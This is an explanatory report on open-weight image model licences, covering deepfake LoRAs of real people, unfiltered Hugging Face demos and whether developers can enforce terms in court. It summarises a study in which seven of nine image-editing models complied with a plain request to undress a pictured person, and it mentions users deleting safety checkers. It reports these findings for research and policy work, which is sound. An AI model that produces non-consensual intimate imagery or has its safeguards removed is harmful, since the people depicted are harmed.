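Derivatives could instead inherit labels. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of earlier models and datasets beside an item's own label, and to warn users when they conflict. The LoRA's page would show the generator's OpenRAIL label even though the hobbyist left the field blank. This would correct the most innocent mistakes with little effort from uploaders. However, it works only if uploaders name the base model, and they had done so for only 29.6 percent of models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Standard formats for listing a product's components, such as SPDX and CycloneDX, can already record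 the whole chain of models and datasets, but no tool fills them in automatically.

*Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the present mixture of licences with ModelGo, a small family of licences written for models. Publishers would combine standard options, such as attribution, non-commercial use and responsible use, which should make it easier to tell whether two models can be used in the same app. But a hobbyist could leave out a ModelGo licence as easily as any other.

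Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need people to comply to add a contract or an access gate to the licence. In the example, the developer would have a record of the hobbyist's acceptance and could ask them to correct the LoRA's page. But the programmer might have copied the generator from a mirror, and the campaigner would still have no connection to the developer.

Even with better labels, the developer could not see how people use the model. McDuff and colleagues point out that code scanners can find a restricted model inside a program but are less able to detect forbidden uses of it. For example, a scanner would find the same program on the campaigner's computer as on a textbook illustrator's. McDuff and colleagues suggest public forums for reporting violations, and fingerprints or watermarks to trace models and their outputs.

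## How are released image models used, compared with what their terms allow?

People can ignore a model's licence terms even when every copy keeps the licence label. Researchers can't watch people use a model at home, so they study public activity: the add-ons people upload, the requests they send to online demos and the work they offer to pay for. Most of this research concerns sexual images and images of real people. Much less of it covers other breaches, such as using a non-commercial model for paid work.

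### Counting models of real people

The best-known count comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) covers every model on Civitai that its uploader tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. Most were named after the person they imitated, and an initial check suggested that almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures.

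Some of the people imitated were not famous. More than 1,000 models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. A few accounts had posted many models, including one that had posted 975, but about half of the 2,804 accounts had posted only one. The 100 most popular models accounted for nearly a tenth of all downloads, and 97 of them imitated women.

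The study's most quoted figure, that 96 percent of the models targeted women, comes from a smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They removed little-used models and copies of the base models, kept only LoRAs from Civitai, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 imitated a real person, and 96 percent of those people appeared from their names to be women. The larger set probably has a similar imbalance, since 6,883 of its models were tagged "female" and 99 "male", though most had neither tag.

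| Base model and host | Models examined | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

Models of real people made up a much higher share of Flux models than of Stable Diffusion models on both sites. Black Forest Labs released the Flux family in August 2024, and by December models of real people made up 44 percent of the new Flux LoRAs in the Civitai sample. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the higher share to better picture quality and cheaper fine-tuning. The search method may also have raised it. Someone who has already published a Stable Diffusion LoRA of an actress has a good reason to put "Flux" in the name of the new version, so a search by name would find many such remakes.

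*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a total very close to the larger count using a different label in Civitai's data, "person of interest". That label was on 33,804 of 221,304 add-ons, or 15.3 percent. Both counts would miss a model that its uploader had labelled as something else.

### Which terms did these models break?

Hawkins and colleagues compared the models with the hosts' rules but did not check the base models' licences. Hugging Face prohibited "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented". None of the model pages the team examined mentioned consent, so the 197 models of real people in the Hugging Face sample probably broke this rule. Uploaders are unlikely to have had permission from film stars, although a few of the models could have been self-portraits.

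Civitai's rules were looser. They prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but this applied to pictures on the site. Anyone could publish a LoRA of an actress as long as the example pictures were decent, even if the description hinted at other uses. The study's abstract says that the models violated the hosts' terms, but its analysis finds that those on Civitai generally went against the intention of the rules, not their wording. Civitai hosted almost all of the nearly 35,000 models, so that figure is not a count of breaches. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

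The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has no clause on impersonation, so publishing a LoRA of a politician doesn't breach it. Someone who uses the LoRA to make a humiliating fake may breach the licence's ban on harassment, but the study has no data on what people do with a LoRA after downloading it.

The study's evidence on sexual intent is also indirect. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5 percent of the celebrity models, "pornstar" on 8.6 percent and "nude" on 0.2 percent. Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words, so the true share of models made for sexual use may be much higher, although some uploaders who mentioned pornography in their descriptions did so to discourage it. Users can also make sexual images with a model made for innocent reasons, by loading a LoRA of somebody's face together with another that produces nudity.

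### What a download doesn't tell you

Nobody knows how many pictures came from the 15 million downloads. One person may download a LoRA and never open it, while another makes thousands of images with it. Someone may also download the same file again after changing computers. An app can use one download to serve many people. MIT News reports that Stephen Casper told Wired that abusive tools are often apps built on an open-source model.

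Civitai reports total downloads since publication and Hugging Face reports monthly downloads, so we can't compare the 1.48 million downloads of Flux and Stable Diffusion models of real people on Civitai with the 78,000 on Hugging Face. The team also found 716 possible duplicates between the sites and did not remove them.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, so they couldn't measure how realistic or how sexual the results were. They could only count published models. They are right that there must be more LoRAs of real people than those on public sites. But the number of abusive images isn't necessarily higher than the number of downloads, because some downloads lead to no abuse.

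During the project, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells closed image generators. The team's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), discloses this and says that Google neither funded nor contributed to the research. The data come from public sites and the team published its code, so others can check the counts.

### Popular demos and their missing filters

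People can also use open-weight models without downloading them. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", demos that run a model from a web page, often for free. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined these demos for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. They reviewed the demos' code, tested the models behind them and spent a week observing what users asked for.

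For the code review, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task on 25 June 2026. They gave the code of those that produce images or video to a language model, GLM-5.2, and asked it to look for filters. It found checks on outputs in 3 percent and no checks on prompts or uploaded pictures. Senator Maggie Hassan writes in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) that the review covered nearly 500 Spaces. That means about 15 had a filter, and most of those used Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

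The language model could have overlooked an unusual filter, and the study doesn't report how often it made mistakes. The review also covered only each Space's own code, so it could have missed filters on another company's server that handles a demo's requests, or an image model trained to refuse some requests.

Running Stable Diffusion without a filter doesn't breach its licence. Running Black Forest Labs' larger klein model without one in a demo probably would, because its licence requires either a filter or manual review, and a demo that returns pictures within seconds is too fast for manual review. Bouchaud and Semenzin found no filter on 97 percent of the Spaces, but they don't match the Spaces to licences, and only some of these demos would be in breach of one.

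### Seven models out of nine

To see whether the lack of filters mattered, the researchers tested nine models that power the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a plain six-word request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that mainstream services such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

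The test is strong evidence that the seven models are easy to misuse, because the researchers didn't disguise the request or retrain the models. It is weaker evidence about the other two, which might have complied if the request had been worded differently. All nine models also came from the top of one ranking, so they can't represent everything on the site.

News reports and Hassan's letter say that seven of nine demos undressed a woman, but Bouchaud and Semenzin describe a test of the models behind the demos. Testing the demos themselves would give a different result if one of those Spaces had its own filter. Filters were rare in the code review, so the difference is probably small.

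Together, the two tests show that a user could easily get such an image from a popular model, and that the demo's operator was unlikely to stop it. They didn't measure how many users try.

### A week of requests

For the third part, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces had neutral names and a notice telling users not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. The Spaces never produced an image, and every user got an error message. The researchers kept only the submitted text and pictures, not account names or IP addresses.

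The researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages in one week. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight AI model from Google, to sort the requests and checked some of its decisions by hand. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Kind of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
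| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of those 655 | 622 |
| Sexual and involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Only 39 requests involved a recognisable person, a very different pattern from the celebrity models on Civitai. An editing tool needs just one photograph, so a user can make a fake of a neighbour without first training a LoRA.

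Some of the 655 requests to undress or sexualise somebody may not have been attempts to make NCII. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that they couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. Undressing an invented woman in a picture doesn't abuse anyone. They nonetheless consider it highly likely that users who submitted such requests were trying to make non-consensual images of a real person. That is a reasonable guess for many of them, but the data can't confirm it for any particular picture and contain nothing about consent.

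Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, so that rule would not cover an invented person or a consenting adult. The policy also forbids all sexual content involving minors, regardless of consent. The 53 requests involving a minor are therefore the clearest attempted breaches in the study, provided the classifier judged age correctly. It would have been most reliable when the user stated an age and least reliable with a photograph of someone who could be 17 or 20. The study gives no error rate for this group, and with so few cases, ten mistakes would change the result considerably.

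### Is 73 percent a minimum?

Bouchaud and Semenzin call their figure of 73 percent a lower bound on the share of explicit content that such Spaces handle, because they did not advertise their own Space as sexual. This is convincing for demos advertised as undressing tools, which must attract a higher share. For ordinary image editors, the true figure could be higher or lower.

One problem is that every request failed, so users may have rephrased their requests and tried again, and each new version counts. The researchers recorded no accounts, so they can't tell how many people made the 789 sexual requests. If people with sexual requests tried three times on average and everybody else tried once, the 789 sexual requests would have come from 263 people and the other 292 from 292 people, so 47 percent of users would have wanted something sexual.

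Removing duplicates could also have raised the share of sexual requests. Many people ask an image editor to remove a background, in much the same words. If the researchers treated requests with identical text as duplicates even when the pictures differed, dozens of these would have been reduced to one, while long, detailed sexual requests would all have remained. The researchers don't explain how they defined duplicates.

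New and unknown demos may also attract unusual users. Someone who wants to repair an old family photograph will probably use a popular tool or ask ChatGPT, while someone whose request other services have refused has more reason to keep trying unfamiliar ones. Other errors would work in the opposite direction, for example if the classifier missed coded language or the notice about personal information deterred some people.

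The main uncertainty is about who used these particular Spaces in that week, and a larger sample would not resolve it. With 1,081 requests, the margin of error would already be less than 3 percentage points if they were a random sample of all requests to such demos.

The figure is even harder to apply to people who run models at home. They have usually bought a suitable computer and learned to use the software, so they may include more professional artists than the users of a free demo. They also have complete privacy, which may attract people who want to make abusive images. No comparable log of their requests exists.

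*Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless makes a much broader claim, that AI-generated NCII likely accounts for more than half of generative AI usage. Its evidence includes estimates that Grok produced over 3 million sexualised images while the trend was being widely shared, and a report that 98 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic. Neither covers generative AI as a whole, which includes chatbots, programming tools and images that aren't deepfakes. The evidence does show that sexual abuse is a major use of some image tools and that deepfake research has neglected it. Of the 39 heavily cited technical papers reviewed, 34 did not mention sexual abuse.

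### What else people make

Most add-ons on Civitai do not imitate a real person. In Wagner and Cetinic's data, about 85 percent lacked the "person of interest" label, while half of all models were tagged "character" and a third "anime". Of the 30 most downloaded add-ons, 14 appear from their names and tags to improve picture quality in general, for example by adding detail or correcting badly drawn hands. Others imitate Chinese ink painting or line drawing. Six are openly sexual, including Nudify XL, which has 363,060 downloads. The general tools are useful for both landscapes and pornography, so we can't infer from their popularity what people made with them.

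Wagner and Cetinic analysed more than 40 million images posted on Civitai and found that the share rated unsuitable for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. This category may be broader than it sounds, because in a related analysis they counted everything above the site's mildest rating, and the next rating up covers revealing clothes and light gore as well as mild sexual content. The data also include only images that people chose to post, on a site that attracts people who want adult content, so they may miss other uses, such as making slides for a school lesson.

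Much of the adult content on Civitai shows invented characters, and the Stable Diffusion licence usually allows such pictures if the characters are adults. However, among the popular models whose training captions the researchers could read, about 5.6 percent had captions containing terms that usually refer to sexualised drawings of children. Automatic captioning tools may have added some of these terms, but users of a model trained to draw such pictures could easily break the licence's ban on exploiting minors and, in some countries, the law.

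Paid requests give a better view of what people want, because requesters have to describe it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 "bounties" posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. In each, a user offered the site's virtual currency for a model or a picture. Adult content made up 48 percent, and requests for fictional characters without adult content made up 30 percent. The remainder included clothing, scenery, art styles and logos. Real people were the subject of 323 bounties, or 6.7 percent, and 289 of those were for women. Of the 323, 24 were openly sexual, although the researchers couldn't see what buyers did with the models they received.

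Some of the requests for fictional characters may also breach Stable Diffusion's licence, which forbids any use that breaks the law. Many such characters belong to film studios or game companies, and a picture of one can infringe copyright. Fan art could therefore be a more common breach than deepfakes, but whether a particular picture is unlawful depends on the country and the use, and none of these studies includes a count of such cases.

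### Paid work under non-commercial terms

The bounties also provide the closest available evidence on whether people ignore non-commercial terms. Civitai put a notice on some requests for real people's likenesses, stating that the site allowed only non-commercial use and pictures suitable for work. Ghosh and colleagues found this notice on 86 percent of the non-sexual requests for real people and 58 percent of the sexual ones, about 270 requests in total. Each of these requests offered payment right next to the rule against commercial use.

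Whether they broke the rule is debatable. A buyer could say he wanted the picture for himself, even though the maker earned a few dollars from it. Civitai also ran the market and sold the currency, so users had some reason to think it approved. In August 2024 the site banned bounties for depictions of real people, but such bounties continued to appear.

This was a host's rule about likenesses, so it doesn't show how often people break a developer's non-commercial licence. There seems to be no published count of, for example, advertising agencies that use the larger klein model without paying for a commercial licence. Such a breach would be hard for outsiders to detect, because a designer who uses the model for a client's logo has no reason to mention it.

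## Could a developer enforce the terms in court, and has any tried?

A designer who uses a non-commercial model for a client's logo may have broken its licence, but the developer needs a legal claim to enforce it in court. The two main options are copyright and contract. In a copyright claim, the developer argues that the designer copied a protected work without permission. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never saw the licence, but the claim works only if copyright protects the model's weights and the broken term limits the permission to copy. In a contract claim, the developer doesn't have to own anything, but must prove that the designer agreed to the term and broke it, and must have some remedy to ask for.

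In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) examine both routes under US law and conclude that most restrictions on open-weight models would be hard to enforce. They knew of no developer that had asked a court for damages or an injunction (an order to do or stop something) over its terms. Lemley was one of Stability AI's lawyers in a copyright suit by artists (Stability AI, *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint*, 2024). The paper doesn't obviously favour Stability AI, since it casts doubt on the kind of licence the company publishes.

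### Conditions and promises

US courts divide the terms of a copyright licence into conditions and promises (called covenants). A condition limits the permission to copy, so someone who ignores it infringes copyright by copying without permission. Someone who breaks a promise still has permission to copy, so the licensor can sue only for breach of contract. For infringement, a developer that registered its copyright in time can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss, while contract damages normally cover only the developer's losses from the breach.

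The leading case on open-source licences is Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), about free software for controlling model trains. A company had copied some of its files into a commercial product without the credits and notices the licence required. The appeals court held that these requirements were conditions of the licence, partly because it allowed copying "provided that" users met them. The author could therefore sue for copyright infringement even though he gave the software away.

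In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Players of the online game World of Warcraft had agreed not to use bots, programs that play the game automatically. The court found that using a bot didn't involve any of those rights. A computer copies the game into its memory whenever the game runs, but the court didn't consider that enough, because a software company could then turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by banning it in the licence.

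Running an image model also copies the weights into memory, so a developer who sued a user over a harassing picture would face the same objection. Attachment A of CompVis's licence begins "You agree not to use", which is worded as a promise, and harassing someone isn't one of the acts that copyright reserves to authors. The use restrictions appear under a heading that labels them "conditions", but under MDY that label wouldn't be decisive.

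The flow-down clause provides a stronger basis for a copyright claim. It permits distribution "provided that You meet the following conditions", much like the licence in Jacobsen, and distribution is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A hobbyist who forgets to include the licence with a harmless derivative may therefore be more exposed to a copyright claim than someone who uses the original model to make NCII.

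### Does anyone own the weights?

Both kinds of copyright claim fail if nobody holds copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley think this is likely, for two reasons.

Copyright requires a human author. In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes the picture but the machine determines how it is made. Henderson and Lemley apply this reasoning to training, where a developer chooses the data and the method but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights, which nobody chooses individually.

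The other reason is that US copyright doesn't cover a procedure, process or method of operation. Weights arguably fall into this category, because they are instructions for turning an input into an output.

The best comparison for a developer claiming copyright in model weights is with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect object code even though people can't read it, and someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, not just a functional part of it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates source code written by a programmer into object code, whereas nobody writes a text that training translates into weights.

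The developer could also claim authorship by analogy with photography. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author because of choices such as pose and lighting, even though the camera makes the picture. Someone who selects and captions a few thousand images to give a model a particular look makes comparable choices. But unlike a photographer, who can largely foresee the picture, a developer cannot foresee the value of any weight. No court had settled the question when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

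They consider three other things a developer might claim to own:

- **The training collection.** US law can protect a creative selection of material, but collecting whatever is available online is not creative, and AI developers usually don't own the individual works.
- **The code that runs the model.** Copyright probably protects it, but users can run the weights with other software.
- **Works stored inside the model.** A developer could train a model to memorise something the developer had written, then claim that every copy of the model contains it. AI companies are unlikely to try this, because they deny in court that their models store other people's works.

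European law seems to offer little more. Henderson and Lemley cite the legal scholar Begoña Gonzalez Otero as making a similar argument about EU copyright. The EU also has a separate database right, which rewards investment in collecting and checking data and doesn't require creativity. It might cover a carefully assembled set of training images, but it probably doesn't cover weights. Training creates the weights, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that investment in creating data doesn't count.

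### When a click makes a contract

A contract claim doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights. The best precedent for developers is ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on CD, with a licence that limited the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the data online. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, enforced the licence as a contract even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. A non-commercial licence for unprotected weights would be very similar.

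Later courts have focused on whether the user had fair notice of the terms. In Chabolla v. ClassPass (2025), the Ninth Circuit explained that courts enforce "clickwrap" agreements, which users must actively accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are posted somewhere on a site that never asks users to agree. A "sign-in wrap" places a notice near a button that continuing means accepting the terms, and whether it binds users depends on the details.

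The tick box on Stable Diffusion's original download form was a clickwrap, while a model page with a licence label and an open download button is closer to a browsewrap. Developers themselves don't always use the safer clickwrap design. For example, Henderson and Lemley reproduce a demo that Stability AI ran on Hugging Face with no link to its terms.

A contract also binds only the people who made it. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a court rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data had breached its terms by collecting public posts, because Bright Data could see them without logging in. Courts have occasionally allowed restrictions to follow software from one owner to the next. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for a model, because there may be no property for the restriction to attach to.

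### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable in the United States. State law governs contracts, but under a rule called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The reasoning is that Congress left some things free for everyone to copy, and a company shouldn't be able to take that freedom away with a standard form contract.

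Courts disagree about when this happens. Most ask whether the contract claim requires something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In ProCD, the agreement itself was enough. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, was stricter in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius's website published song lyrics owned by others, and its terms prohibited copying them. Genius sued Google for breach of contract, alleging that Google had displayed its transcriptions. The court held that this was really a claim about copying and dismissed it.

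In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, took a broader approach. X wanted to stop Bright Data from collecting users' public posts, which X didn't own. Alsup asked whether X's claim would interfere with the aims of copyright law. He decided it would, because it would create a private copyright system through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He noted that privacy laws serve a different purpose and should remain enforceable.

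The table applies Henderson and Lemley's reading of these cases to three common restrictions, assuming that the user agreed to them.

| Approach | No training of competing models | No commercial use | No NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCD | More likely to survive, but antitrust law may void it | Almost certain to survive | Likely to survive |
| ML Genius | Likely to fail | Fails if the forbidden use amounts to copying unprotected material | Better chance, because the harm isn't the copying |
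| X Corp. | Likely to fail | Doubtful | Uncertain, but public policy favours it |

A non-commercial term resembles a promise to pay for commercial use, and most courts enforce promises to pay. Black Forest Labs would have a good argument on this basis, because it sells commercial licences for models it otherwise offers on non-commercial terms.

Developers may find contract claims easier in Europe. In Ryanair v PR Aviation (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law doesn't stop a company from using a contract to restrict how others use a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. National contract law still applies.

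Other US statutes probably don't help. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a user who removes a model's filter and makes NCII isn't committing computer hacking, because the user already had lawful access to the files. The Copyright Office's position is that bypassing an AI model's guardrails doesn't break the law against defeating copy protection.

### "Enforceable" by whom?

The lawyer Mitchell points out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* that the flow-down clause in BigScience's licence requires the use restrictions to be "an enforceable provision" of the next agreement, but doesn't specify who may enforce them. The Stable Diffusion licence has the same wording. This problem would remain even if courts accepted every argument for developers.

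In Mitchell's example, BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a person online. The company could probably sue, because the parties to a contract can normally enforce it. BigScience might be able to sue as a copyright owner, depending on who developed what. The victim made no agreement with anyone, so she would have to persuade a court that the licence was meant to benefit people like her. Mitchell compares her position to that of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software group that sued the television maker Vizio for source code as a buyer of its televisions, not as the author of the code.

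Under the licence, distributors must also "require" their users to comply. Mitchell notes that it doesn't say they must make users "agree", which would clearly call for a contract. He could argue either way on whether a distributor must threaten or sue users who break the rules.

The RAIL Initiative's FAQ leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion, which suggests that no licensor has to sue. The preamble to CompVis's licence says the restrictions exist so that the licensor can enforce them against misuse. Neither passage gives the victim of misuse a claim or settles whether the original developer can sue a stranger who uses somebody else's derivative of the model.

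Mitchell suspects that such licences may serve more to express developers' concern than to pursue abusers. He describes a stronger licence that would clearly bind users, require distributors to enforce the rules and report suspected breaches, and let victims sue. Few volunteers would want those duties, though, and a hobbyist who shared a LoRA for drawing castles could have to police everyone who downloaded it.

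### A user who clicked

Suppose a man accepts Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence on Hugging Face, downloads the larger klein model and makes fake nudes of a colleague. The company would have a fairly strong contract claim on paper, because it has a record of his acceptance, the licence bans non-consensual intimate imagery by name, and the ban has little to do with copying.

However, the company would struggle to discover or prove the breach. As with a missing filter, it can't see what he does on his own computer, and another model could have made the pictures.

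If the company won, a court could order him to stop using the model and punish him if he disobeyed. Damages would probably be small, because the colleague suffered most of the harm and the company would have to prove its own loss. Mitchell similarly says that when an abuser doesn't have much money, a lawyer may win only a court-backed promise to stop, while lawyers expect to be paid in money.

A copyright claim would add little unless the courts held that copyright protects model weights. If they did, the company could rely on the clause that ends its licence automatically after a breach, and argue that the user infringed copyright each time he loaded the model afterwards. CompVis would find this harder to argue because its licence has no such clause.

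### A user who downloaded from a mirror

Another man downloads the same files from a mirror that doesn't require him to accept any terms, so Black Forest Labs doesn't have his name. The mirror's host may have a record of the download, but the company would need the host's cooperation or a court order to see it.

If someone downloads the model from a mirror without seeing the licence, a contract claim against them would probably fail because they never agreed to the terms. Defining "You" in the licence as anyone who uses the model doesn't create an agreement with a person who has never seen it. A prominent notice on the mirror's page would strengthen the developer's case, though not as much as a tick box.

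His position under copyright law depends almost entirely on whether the weights are protected. If they are, he needs permission to copy them, which only the licence gives, so he has to accept its conditions. If they aren't, the company has no copyright claim. The same applies to the political campaigner who received an OpenRAIL model inside an app with an MIT licence. The original use restrictions probably don't bind the campaigner by contract, and copyright might not help either, because a ban on harmful falsehoods looks like a promise rather than a condition of the licence.

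The developer would have a better case against whoever published a copy without its terms. That person may have clicked through the original gate, and the rule they broke concerns distribution.

### A company that sells the pictures

An advertising agency that sells images from a model licensed only for non-commercial use can be found and may have money to pay damages, but the developer still has to find out which model it used. That can be easy when a company builds a public product. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, describes how the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight language model from Moonshot AI. An independent developer discovered the connection within hours. Outsiders have much less to examine when all they can see is a finished logo.

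Selling a picture may not breach the licence, because a licence can forbid running a model for business but allow the sale of what it produces. ScanCode LicenseDB's *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* reproduces a text that offers the model for "non-commercial and non-production use". Some users understood the original terms to let them sell their images anyway. When version 1.1 dropped a line about commercial outputs, a user asked in the June 2025 thread *Licence v-1.1 removes "commercial outputs" line* whether they could still use the model for client work. Courts often interpret an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it.

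The agency could also argue that an employee accepted the terms only for herself, since Hugging Face gives access to individuals.

If the developer overcame these objections, it would have the best chance of the three of recovering money. Black Forest Labs offers commercial terms for its FLUX [dev] models, so a court could measure the loss by the fee the agency should have paid. The developer would have no contract claim against the agency's customers, because they received only pictures and never agreed to the terms.

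### What developers have done so far

Henderson and Lemley first posted their paper in December 2024, and the version published a few months later still reported no lawsuit by a developer over its terms. They describe Stable Diffusion as a perfect test case, because many people have used it to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII) and its licences would prohibit that. Their claim about the licences is weaker than they suggest, because none of the clauses they quote mentions intimate images.

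Their finding appears to hold in December 2026. No developer seems to have publicly sued anyone for breaking the licence of an open-weight image or text model. Some developers may still have obtained something through private settlements, which might leave no trace.

Companies do sue over licences when they know who the other party is. The legal publisher Fastcase sued the AI company Alexi for breach of contract over a database that Alexi had licensed for internal research only, according to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*. Programmers have also sued AI companies over open-source licences. ITPro's *OpenAI dropped from AI copyright lawsuit* reports that a judge let a case against GitHub and Microsoft continue as a contract claim, but probably without punitive damages. The defendants in both cases were established companies that could pay.

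Developers have used takedown requests more often. Hugging Face publishes a list of the notices it receives, which had 15 entries by July 2024. Stability AI sent one during its dispute with Runway, NovelAI sent one after its model was stolen, and Meta sent one soon after the LLaMA leak. These three were apparently about who could publish the files, not what users did with them. Stability AI sent a second notice in May 2024, but the list doesn't include a reason for it. Hugging Face was still updating the list in 2026, so the total has probably grown.

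Stability AI also got copies of SDXL, a later image generator, taken down. In one case, Hugging Face staff told an uploader to delete a "leaked model", and the uploader removed the folder. On another page, whose owner had written that the file was SDXL 0.9, Hugging Face posted the notice *Access to this model has been disabled*. Stability AI got these results without any court deciding whether it owned the weights.

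A takedown notice still depends on copyright. The sender must state, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or act for the owner, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. If weights have no copyright, a developer can't truthfully state this. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, and GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* gives as one possible reason that the sender doesn't hold the copyright. Under US law, the host then normally restores the files within 14 business days unless the sender goes to court. Meta sent GitHub notices about copies of LLaMA but eventually stopped, as the model spread and people began to contest the notices.

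Some complaints about licences come from other users. A Hugging Face user called deus-ex-machina reported a model based on FLUX.1 [dev] because its uploader had relabelled it as Apache 2.0. Henderson and Lemley say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Such threats rarely become public, so nobody can count how many people complied.

### Why a developer may choose not to sue

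Henderson and Lemley don't think cost is the main obstacle, because the companies involved are among the largest in the world and some lawyers would take a case about serious harm for free. This is less true of image models. CompVis is a university research group, and the copyright notice on its licence names two individuals "and contributors". Stability AI and Runway have disagreed over who could release version 1.5, so a defendant could begin by asking who the licensor is.

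A developer that sued and lost would be worse off than if it had never sued. While the law is unsettled, lawyers for a company using the model may tell it to follow the licence to avoid an expensive case, even one it would probably win. A judgment that nobody owns weights would remove much of that pressure from every user. Mitchell also thinks a credible threat to sue can deter people who have something to lose, and this is the best reply to the view that unenforceable terms are useless.

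Winning could also hurt the developer, because developers collect much of their training data from websites, and many of these now forbid it in their terms. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce standard online terms, those websites could use the precedent against it. The risk is considerable. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) counted 139 copyright suits against AI companies by 31 August. A judge may also have little sympathy for a developer that took other people's work without asking and now objects to how somebody uses the resulting model.

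Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that licence terms discourage honest researchers more than abusers. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, forbids users to remove safety measures or "enable functionality disabled by Meta", with no exception for safety research, and Black Forest Labs uses almost the same words. But they acknowledge that the US constitution prevents the government from banning some harmful speech, including much hate speech, so a private licence may be the only legal restriction on it.

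## What can hosts and payment companies enforce that a licence cannot?

A host can take a model off its site without owning the weights or proving that anyone broke the developer's licence. It relies on its own agreement with the uploader. Gorwa and Veale found that Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, let the company remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it had a concern.

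Hosts can also take milder measures: gating a model, switching off its demo or closing the uploader's account. GitHub seems to have restricted one well-known face-swapping program to logged-in users in 2018, then lifted the restriction the next year. A payment company has no contact with the model or its users, but it can stop a host from taking money.

### Storing a model and running it

A host that only stores weights can see a file, its name and description, any example pictures and the number of downloads. The weights in a LoRA of an actress look much like those in any other LoRA until somebody loads them. The host can't see what people make at home with the files it stores.

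If the host also runs the model, every request passes through its computers or those of a contractor. A company called OctoML once ran Civitai's on-site image generator on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML executives said some of the images the company was generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML then added an image filter. Because the filter ran on OctoML's side, users couldn't delete it the way they can delete Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

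Hugging Face's Spaces are harder to classify because the demos run on the company's computers but other people write the code. The company leaves filtering to those people, and Bouchaud and Semenzin found in their code review that few of them do any. Hugging Face has reportedly said that checking every prompt and every finished image on the site isn't technically feasible.

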